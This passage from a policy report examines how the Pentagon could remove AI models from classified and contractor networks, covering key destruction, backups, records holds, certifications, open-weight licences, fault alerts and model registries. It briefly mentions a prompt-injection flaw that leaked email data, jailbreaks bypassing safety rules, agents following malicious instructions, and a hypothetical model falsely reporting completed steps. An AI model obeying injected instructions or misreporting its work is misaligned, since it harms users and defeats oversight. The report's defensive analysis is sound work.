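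That memorandum ordered a new policy for AI on national security systems within 90 days, including reporting requirements. The policy is supposed to resemble the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", so it could bring the inventory back. Even then, a list of uses might show that an office summarizes reports with AI, but not which version of the model it uses or which machines hold it. The annual inventory under the White House's NSPM-12 has a similar weakness because it only has to count systems.

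A software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program, could fill part of the gap. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal software suppliers to provide them, and his 2022 memorandum extended the order's requirements to national security systems. NSPM-12, which replaced that memorandum, doesn't mention software bills of materials, but an agency can still require one in a contract.

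However, these lists were designed for code. They would include Anthropic's own software library if a product used it to reach Claude, but might show nothing unusual if the product went through a cloud provider's general-purpose library. Newer list formats have fields for AI models, which would solve the problem if suppliers filled them in.

### Cutting access and deleting the weights

Administrators should first cancel the accounts and keys that let programs reach the model, then turn off the endpoint. They have to do this from inside the network. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on without government approval, so a vendor should not be able to delete its own model remotely.

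The usual American guide to erasing storage is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, and its current version is Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025). NIST's July 2025 draft of that version describes three levels of erasure:

| Level | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Software overwrites all the storage a user can reach | Can miss spare areas of a drive |
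| Purge | A built-in command erases the whole drive, or destroys its encryption key | Depends on the maker's design, and on finding every copy of the key |
| Destroy | Staff melt, burn or disintegrate the drive | Nobody can use the drive again |

Overwriting is less reliable on modern drives than on older ones. NIST gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of storage, of which the user can reach only 900. The drive moves data around to spread wear, so pieces of a file may survive in the part the user can't overwrite.

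If the weights were encrypted from the start, destroying the encryption key makes them unreadable, typically in a fraction of a second. Overwriting a terabyte at 500 megabytes per second takes about 33 minutes. NIST notes that destroying the key may be the only workable method in a cloud, where customers have no access to the physical drives. But NIST warns against relying on this method if anyone stored the data before turning on encryption, or if a backup copy of the key might exist.

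An agency can make deletion much easier by encrypting each model with its own key when it installs the model. If the model shares a key with the agency's databases, destroying that key would make the databases unreadable too. Staff also have to restart the servers, because a server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running the model after the key is destroyed.

NIST wrote its guidance to keep secrets from leaking, while the main aim here is to stop people from using the model. The weights of an untuned model contain no government secrets, so staff don't need to destroy a drive that stays in a guarded room. Ordinary deletion, plus a check that nobody can load the files, may be enough. Weights tuned on secret documents need the same care as the documents. The NSA has its own, stricter rules for classified drives, which generally require staff to destroy a solid-state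 drive before it leaves classified control.

### Backups

Staff can accidentally restart a model they meant to delete if the system has a backup site. Many systems keep a copy at a second site that takes over automatically if the first one fails. Turning off only the main endpoint may trigger the switch to the second site and start the copy there.

An older backup may hold an entire system, and staff often can't delete only the model from it. They can destroy the whole backup and lose everything else in it, or keep it until it expires. If they keep it, they should label it and change the restore instructions so that whoever restores it deletes the model before reconnecting the system. If backups are kept for a year, the model won't be completely gone until a year after the last backup that included it.

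### Reasons to keep a copy

Under the Federal Records Act, federal agencies may destroy records only through approved procedures, and NIST's draft advises system owners to consult records officers before they erase anything. A commercial model is probably not a record, any more than a copy of Microsoft Word is. Prompts, answers and tool logs are much more likely to be records, because they show what officials knew and did. A version of the model that the agency tuned on its own documents is more likely to be a record than the original model, but less likely than the logs.

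Lawsuits have the same effect because they can lead to a litigation hold, an instruction to preserve anything that might be evidence. Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, three days after the date on Davies's first memo. A copy of the weights could have been evidence for either side in the dispute over tampering, so deleting every copy that spring would have been risky.

A removal may also be reversed. On 3 April, after Judge Lin's injunction, the General Services Administration announced that it was restoring the Anthropic models it had suspended in February, according to the law firm Wiley. It could do this quickly because Anthropic still hosted the models. An agency that had deleted the weights from an isolated network would have had to bring them across the air gap again. This is a good reason to keep the weights in storage for a while when a model is removed over a contract dispute, but officials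 should prevent an easy return if the model is dangerous.

Even so, investigators should normally keep one copy of a faulty model. Evaluators need it to work out which past answers were wrong, and new questions may arise months later. The developer may have an identical original, but it won't have the agency's tuned version. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, though that may not cover a government variant. If officials suspect the developer of tampering, they need a copy that the developer has never been able to change.

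The risk of keeping a copy is that somebody may use it. A command that preferred the old model might ask for it back during a crisis. Storing the copy on an encrypted drive in a safe, with the key split between two officials from different offices, makes it difficult to use. The agency should also set a review date and check the licence, which may require it to destroy every copy when the contract ends.

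### How contractors showed compliance in 2026

The Pentagon relied mostly on contractors to report on themselves. Breaking Defense found that they did so through a publicly accessible online form hosted by Microsoft. The form is convenient for reporting unclassified uses of Claude, such as writing marketing material, but nobody could properly use it to describe a copy of the model on a classified network.

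Large contractors passed the order down to their suppliers, and some did so gently. In April, the drone maker General Atomics (2026) told its suppliers to read Davies's memo and "take appropriate measures, as needed, to comply", and said it "may reach out" to confirm that they had. The notice included no request for an inventory or evidence of deletion.

Other requests were much stricter. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) reports that by July, contractors were receiving forms that varied by office, and that some large contractors had written their own. On one type, a supplier could either certify that a comprehensive audit of its own systems and its suppliers had found no Anthropic products, or admit to using them and attach a plan to remove them by a fixed date. Some simpler forms were so badly worded that a company could arguably tick either box.

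Companies also complained that they didn't know what counted as use. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four associations filed on Anthropic's side, said their members had no clear guidance on work done with Claude's help. It argued that once Claude's code is part of a product, "it cannot be cleanly extracted", and that a contractor often can't tell which lines Claude wrote. The associations wanted the court to overturn the ban, so they had reason to stress the difficulty. But Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban’s fallout* (2026) found the same confusion among companies. One of them, Labrynth, had replaced Claude with Gemini in its customer products but was still using Claude to write its own code.

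The law didn't settle whether that was allowed. The government's concession about writing code with Claude applied to only one of the two designations. The other, which is still in force, bars contractors from using Anthropic's products "as part of the performance" of a contract. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026) warns that this might include writing code that ends up in a Pentagon system. The orders never clearly required contractors to replace everything derived from Claude, but a cautious contractor couldn't rule out that they did.

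### Why a signature is weak evidence

The person who signs a compliance form can only report what the company has found. The standard contract clause requires a "reasonable inquiry" into whether a company uses the banned products, but its definition of that term does not require an audit. A company can ask its managers, hear that nobody uses Claude, and sign in good faith while a copy remains on a test server. Many of Kaspersky's customers also did not know they had its software.

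Many of the longer questionnaires invoked the False Statements Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly lie to the government. This should discourage fraud, but it does little to prevent honest mistakes. It also gives lawyers a reason to narrow companies' answers. Mayer Brown advises companies to state which contracts and systems they checked and to avoid "certifying more than the company has actually verified". This is sound advice and makes the statements more accurate, but it also means they leave out the systems nobody checked.

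Logs are stronger evidence. If an endpoint handled 4,000 requests a day and its log shows none after 1 June, people have almost certainly stopped using it. Deletion records show when an administrator erased a file or key. For physical drives, NIST recommends a certificate with the serial number, the method, the tool, and the name and signature of whoever checked the result. But according to the draft, such records show only that someone erased those drives, not that the organization erased every drive it should have. If nobody listed a server, it has no certificate and may have no log.

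Hardware attestation can show which model a server is running. A chip in the server hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. If the serving software also hashes the weights, an official elsewhere on the network can confirm that the server has loaded the replacement. This doesn't rule out a copy of the old weights on another disk. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to check small devices for leftover data. The checker sends enough random data to fill a device's memory, and the device must return a result that it can compute only by storing all of that data, which leaves no room for anything old. The method would be slow on a large server and wouldn't detect a drive that someone had unplugged.

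Inspectors can look for copies that nobody reported. The Pentagon's security agency already reviews cleared contractors' facilities, so its staff could also search their machines for the model's hashes and for very large files. They should search every machine if they can. If 2 of a contractor's 100 servers hold a leftover copy, checking 20 at random has only about a 36% chance of finding at least one of them.

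### An example: three contractors and two backup sites

In a hypothetical case, a system on a Secret network summarizes aircraft maintenance reports. One contractor hosts the model, another built the product, and a small firm fine-tuned the weights. The system has two backup sites. One takes over automatically if the main site fails, and the other stores a full copy of the system every month and keeps each copy for a year. After seven months of use, evaluators find that the model leaves out serious defects, and officials order its removal.

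| Place | What is there | What staff do | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The endpoint, a master copy, and copies on eight servers | Turn off the endpoint, destroy the key, restart the servers | Request logs, key record, hash search |
| Product builder | A product that calls "summary-default", one test copy, 14 programs the model wrote | Connect the replacement, delete the test copy, review the programs | Search by government staff, a signed review of each program |
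| Tuning firm | The tuned weights and three versions saved during training | Hand over one tuned copy, then destroy the drives | Serial numbers, a government witness |
| First backup site | A live duplicate | Turn off automatic takeover, then delete the duplicate | A practice failure that doesn't start the old model |
| Second backup site | Seven monthly copies | Label them and change the restore instructions | A test restore, a list of expiry dates |

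The system owner starts with the first backup site, which would otherwise restore the model within minutes. The host then turns off the endpoint. The endpoint's logs show nine accounts, including one from an office nobody had listed. That office runs a program every three months to decide which aircraft need inspection, so someone has to warn it that its last two lists may have missed aircraft.

On day 3, the records officer says to keep the prompts and answers, and investigators lock the tuned copy in a safe. By day 12, staff have deleted all the working copies. The last monthly backup won't expire for almost a year. The owner should tell headquarters these dates and that a copy is in the safe, instead of saying that the model has been "removed".

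If each of the five places has a 90% chance of having found all its copies, the chance that all five did is about 59% (0.9^5). If searches by government staff raise each place's chance to 99%, the combined chance rises to about 95%. Those searches would still miss any unregistered copy held outside the five listed places.

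## Open-weight models on contractor and intelligence networks

Unregistered copies are especially likely with open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights from a public site such as Hugging Face, and a contractor or agency can then take them onto a classified network without telling the developer. The developer has no list of customers to warn, can't install a fix, and usually has no right to demand the model back. When OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, it said in the documentation that it could not add safeguards to downloaded copies or revoke access to them.

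This applies less to open-weight models that a cloud provider hosts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025), two of Meta's Llama 3 models were approved for sensitive unclassified military work on Bedrock, the company's hosted AI service. AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron were available in Bedrock's government regions. AWS knows who its customers are and can warn them about faults or withdraw a model, but an engineer who downloads the same weights and runs them in a secure building has to find out about faults some other way.

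Some developers have partial records of who has downloaded their models. Meta has asked people who download Llama for their name and organization, so it may know that someone at a defence contractor downloaded a copy in 2024. It wouldn't know whether the files reached a classified network or what the contractor had made from them.

### Confirmed use

The best-documented case is CamoGPT, a chatbot that the Army's AI Integration Center first deployed in spring 2024. Comanse (2025), in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, reported that it had 75,000 users and could process classified data on SIPRNet, the military's Secret network. "Our team does not train LLMs," said Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project. The team instead hosts published models from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral. It had eight people, five of them contractors. If one of those models turned out to be unsafe, the team would have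 to do most of what a vendor normally does.

CamoGPT was available on the Secret network by October 2024, when the U.S. Marine Corps' *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* (2024) told Marines how to open an account. The notice warned that the system was experimental and could produce "entirely incorrect results", and it made users responsible for checking its answers.

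Meta's acceptable use policy barred military uses of Llama until November 2024, when the company made an exception for US agencies and their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named 14 partner companies, including Palantir, Lockheed Martin and Scale AI. Scale had already fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a product for work such as planning operations. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that military and national security officials were using it in several classified environments, partly as an experiment.

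Contractors also run Llama on their own machines. Lockheed Martin (2024) put it into LMText Navigator, a tool that processes large amounts of data on the company's premises. Those machines are not necessarily classified, but a model that a contractor uses internally can still affect its government work.

There is much less evidence about intelligence agencies. Scale AI's *Scale Public Sector* says the company can support classified work on SIPRNet and on JWICS, the Top Secret network that intelligence agencies use, but this doesn't show that any of those agencies is running Defense Llama. Clegg wrote that IBM was bringing Llama to national security agencies' own data centres, but he didn't name an agency.

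### Announced but not confirmed

When the Pentagon signed its classified-network agreements in May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", Breaking Defense reported. The Army had already been hosting open-weight models for some time, so he was presumably referring to direct agreements with their developers. Two of the eight companies, Nvidia and Reflection, specialize in open models or make them a large part of their business.

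Reflection had no model to deploy when it signed. It unveiled its first open model, Beam, five months later, on 5 October (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*), and posted the weights on Hugging Face on 16 October (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Any classified deployment of Beam would therefore be very recent, and neither Reflection nor the Pentagon is known to have announced one.

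There is more evidence for Nvidia's Nemotron. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* announced in June that Palantir would use Nemotron to build custom models for air-gapped government sites. Stan reported that by October the Pentagon was using Nemotron alongside the commercial models that replaced Claude.

Public evidence that gpt-oss is running on a classified network is harder to find. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists only Claude Gov and two of Amazon's own models at the launch of the company's hosted AI service in a Secret region. AWS may have added gpt-oss since, and an agency could have installed it without any announcement.

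The Army is still developing its own open-weight models. Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate* describes EdgeRunner-Camo, a model announced in August 2026 for local machines in air-gapped environments. The developers said they "will" deploy it, so the announcement doesn't show that soldiers were already using it.

### What the licences allow

OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. Its copyright permission is perpetual and irrevocable, so OpenAI would have no right to demand that anyone stop using the model if it discovered a dangerous fault. The licence ends a user's patent rights if that user files a patent lawsuit over the licensed work, but this provision is unrelated to safety. The licence also disclaims any warranty, so it does not require OpenAI to supply a fix.

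Llama's licence is different because Meta may terminate it if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. But this isn't a right of recall. If Meta finds that Llama misleads its users, a contractor that has followed the terms may continue to use it, while a contractor with a safe copy could lose its licence for breaking a rule about attribution.

An air gap makes even that right hard to use. Meta can't see how a Secret system uses Llama, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a person involved. It also couldn't check whether anyone had deleted the files. Even if Meta proved a breach, it could probably get compensation from an agency but not an order to stop using the model. The same limit can protect a contractor that uses Llama for the government and with the government's consent, but not one that uses it for its own business.

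The licence didn't stop unauthorized military use outside the United States either. Bhaskar (2024), in *Meta is making Llama accessible to U.S. agencies and contractors*, cites a Reuters report that China had built a model for potential military applications on an older version of Llama. Meta's policy forbade such use at the time, but the developers already had the weights.

It is also unclear whether Meta could withdraw its permission for US military use. Clegg's announcement includes no end date or procedure for withdrawal. An agency that depends on Llama should keep a copy of the licence and the permission as they stood when it downloaded the model, since Meta may change the versions on its website.

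### How a warning would travel

Suppose a researcher discovers that an open-weight model sometimes reports that it has completed a step when it hasn't. The researcher can publish the finding or tell the developer, which can then post a notice on the download page and release corrected weights. People who downloaded the model a year ago will see the notice only if they return to the page or follow news about the model.

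A government office then has to confirm the fault and decide whether to issue an alert. Confirming it should be easier than with a closed model, because government testers can download the weights and reproduce the problem without the developer's permission. The NSA would be well placed to do this. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has a key role in the government's voluntary program for testing AI models. Developers' participation in that program matters less for open models, since the NSA can get them anyway.

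The alert then has to reach people who work on the high side. An official at US Central Command, whose team did nearly all its work on SIPRNet, told TechTarget that working on a classified network is "like working in a barren wasteland". A notice on Hugging Face would be useless to that team until somebody brought it onto the network.

Contractors are harder to reach because no single office knows which of them have the model. The Pentagon's security agency oversees more than 10,000 cleared facilities and could send the alert to the security officer at each one. Each officer would then need to ask the company's engineers whether they used the model. Large contractors would also have to ask their suppliers.

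Even an engineer who reads the alert may not realize that it applies. An administrator would easily connect a warning about Llama with Defense Llama, but couldn't tell from the name "CamoGPT" whose model it uses. EdgeRunner built an earlier military model on gpt-oss, and the name "EdgeRunner-Camo" doesn't indicate which base model it uses.

An agency using OpenAI's hosted models under the company's Pentagon agreement should be able to ask OpenAI engineers with security clearances to explain a fault. Someone running gpt-oss on an isolated server would have no such contact, even though OpenAI trained that model too.

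Reports from users have to go through just as many steps to get back to the model's developer. The Marine Corps gave CamoGPT users a help desk address and a feedback form, so complaints would go to the Army's team. Llama's acceptable use policy includes a request that users tell Meta about bugs and other problems that could lead to a violation, but Apache 2.0 has no similar request. The Army's team could fix a problem locally, and other organizations using the same model might never hear of it.

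### Do vulnerability databases cover unsafe behaviour?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the main public list of software flaws, gives each flaw a number that scanners and government orders can refer to. It covers flaws that can damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, including flaws in AI products. In 2025, for example, Microsoft's Copilot received a CVE number for a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email extract a user's data. A model's tendency to invent sources would normally fall outside the list because it doesn't give an attacker a way to cause this kind of damage.

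Other channels cover more kinds of behaviour but have less power to make anyone respond.

| Channel | Would it cover a model that misleads its users? | Who has to act? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Usually only if the fault weakens security | Nobody, unless another rule requires it |
| CISA's catalog of exploited flaws | No, since a flaw needs a CVE number and evidence of attacks | Civilian agencies |
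| CERT Coordination Center notes | Perhaps, if the fault has a security aspect | Nobody |
| AI Vulnerability Database and AI Incident Database | Yes | Nobody |
| US Cyber Command notices | Perhaps, if the command treats it as a threat to military networks | Pentagon components |

The CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University, came fairly close to issuing the kind of alert needed in April 2025, when it published a note on two ways to make several companies' chatbots ignore their safety rules. The AI Vulnerability Database covers ethical and performance failures as well as security flaws, but no agency has to check it.

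In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, reported that agents using DeepSeek's most secure open-weight model were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow malicious instructions. This was a useful warning, but the evaluation report set no deadline and did not instruct anyone to remove the model.

Warnings about unsafe behaviour can be published, but no public outlet can make a contractor on a classified network respond. The simplest improvement would be to give serious behavioural faults their own numbers, as CVE does for software vulnerabilities. A Pentagon order could then cite a number and list the affected versions, so recipients wouldn't have to work out from a research paper whether their model had the fault.

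### Independence and its costs

Open weights would have prevented much of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A developer cannot refuse a use that its licence already permits, and the government can keep the model if relations break down. Michael said in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and the War Department announced the agreements as part of an effort to prevent "AI vendor lock". Misha Laskin, Reflection's chief executive, goes further, saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

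Safety is the other main argument for open weights. NVIDIA says that independent reviewers can find vulnerabilities and unintended behaviours that one organization may miss. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that safety and security are "frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot. The weights are as unreadable as any other model's, but outside researchers can run unlimited tests on them, examine what happens inside the model as it answers, and compare results. If one laboratory misses a fault, another has a good chance of finding it. Government testers could also repeat a public experiment on a classified network with identical weights, which they can't do with a closed model unless the vendor supplies its weights.

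An agency can also try to correct an open model itself, but it would need skilled people. Reflection trained Beam over two months on several thousand high-end graphics cards, according to Deutscher. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power, but the CamoGPT team said it didn't train models at all. When the Army wanted a model tuned to its own work, it turned to EdgeRunner, whose model reduced errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. Getting help was probably sensible, but the Army could now depend on a contractor for fixes rather than on the original developer.

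Customization can cause new faults too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless examples could make it less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Two contractors that start with the same weights could therefore end up with different safety problems. Reflection supplies tools for measuring how changes affect Beam's safety guardrails, and an agency should run such tests before using each tuned version.

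The greatest danger is that an old model remains in use because nobody is responsible for replacing it. The vendor of a hosted commercial model usually announces when it will stop supporting a version, but a downloaded model can run for as long as the hardware works. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* (2026) reported that the Army moved CamoGPT back to a research role after launching a newer platform. After a change like this, a platform's team can lose staff and attention while it still has users on classified networks who rely on its older models.

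Open weights seem to be a good safeguard against losing access to a model, but a poor way to save money on maintenance. They make most sense for agencies that pay a team to follow public warnings, test new versions and retire old ones. An office that downloads a model because it is free and then doesn't maintain it would be safer with a hosted service.

### Substitutes for a recall

No developer can recall a downloaded model, so the government has to be able to remove it. An approved-model list is a reasonable start. DefenseScoop reported that the Army's newer platform, the Enterprise LLM Workspace, gave users access to more than 23 approved models. Officials can protect everyone on such a platform by removing an unsafe model once. According to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, the service planned to bring the platform to SIPRNet and higher networks, which could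 make offices less tempted to install their own copies.

But a list of approved models doesn't show where the copies are. To track them, the Pentagon would need a registry listing every installed copy with its version and hashes, the model it came from, the system it runs on, and a person to call. A warning about Beam, for example, would have to list the hashes of every version, because Reflection published a standard version and several smaller ones that store each number less precisely. The files are public, so the government can calculate the hashes itself.

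A registry of classified systems would be valuable to a spy, so it should stay on the classified network. Staff can copy public warnings about faulty models into that network each day and compare them with the registry there, so nobody outside learns which systems are affected.

A complete registry would also save a lot of searching. If 10,000 facilities each spent an hour looking for a model that only 50 of them had, the search would take 10,000 hours of staff time. With the registry, officials could call those 50 directly. For a serious fault, they should start with the registered copies and then have every other facility search too, because some contractors will have forgotten to register theirs.

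**Contract duties** could make the registry more complete. The Pentagon could require a contractor to register any model it installs for classified work, pass the same requirement to its suppliers, and report a dangerous fault within 72 hours. For physical goods, a clause added to federal purchasing rules in 2019 already requires many contractors to check a shared government and industry database for defective items and to report critical defects in common items within 60 days. The clause generally leaves out commercial products bought under simplified rules, and 60 days is far too long for a dangerous model, but the same approach would work well. Contractors might object to the paperwork, so the duty should cover only models used for government work, not experiments on an employee's laptop.

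Industry could maintain the public half of this system. More than 30 companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build support for continued access to open models (Kelley, 2026, *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*). A shared list of known faults and corrected versions would suit that aim, since an accident with an abandoned model could lead to calls to restrict all open models.

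Technical controls could enforce the registry on systems that the government manages centrally. Before loading a model, the serving software would check the model's hash against a signed list of approved versions. Officials could then block a faulty version by sending out a new list, which would be only a few kilobytes and easy to move across the air gap. This would work almost like a recall, without giving any company the power to disable models. The software should repeat the check at regular intervals, since a model already in memory would otherwise keep running.

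The list would create its own risk, because one wrong entry could stop the same model everywhere during an operation. Two officials should have to approve each removal, and a local authorizing official should be able to restore a model for a day or so while they sort out a mistake. A fully disconnected site would still need someone to deliver the new list. If the approvals on the old list expired after, say, 90 days, a forgotten copy would then stop loading.
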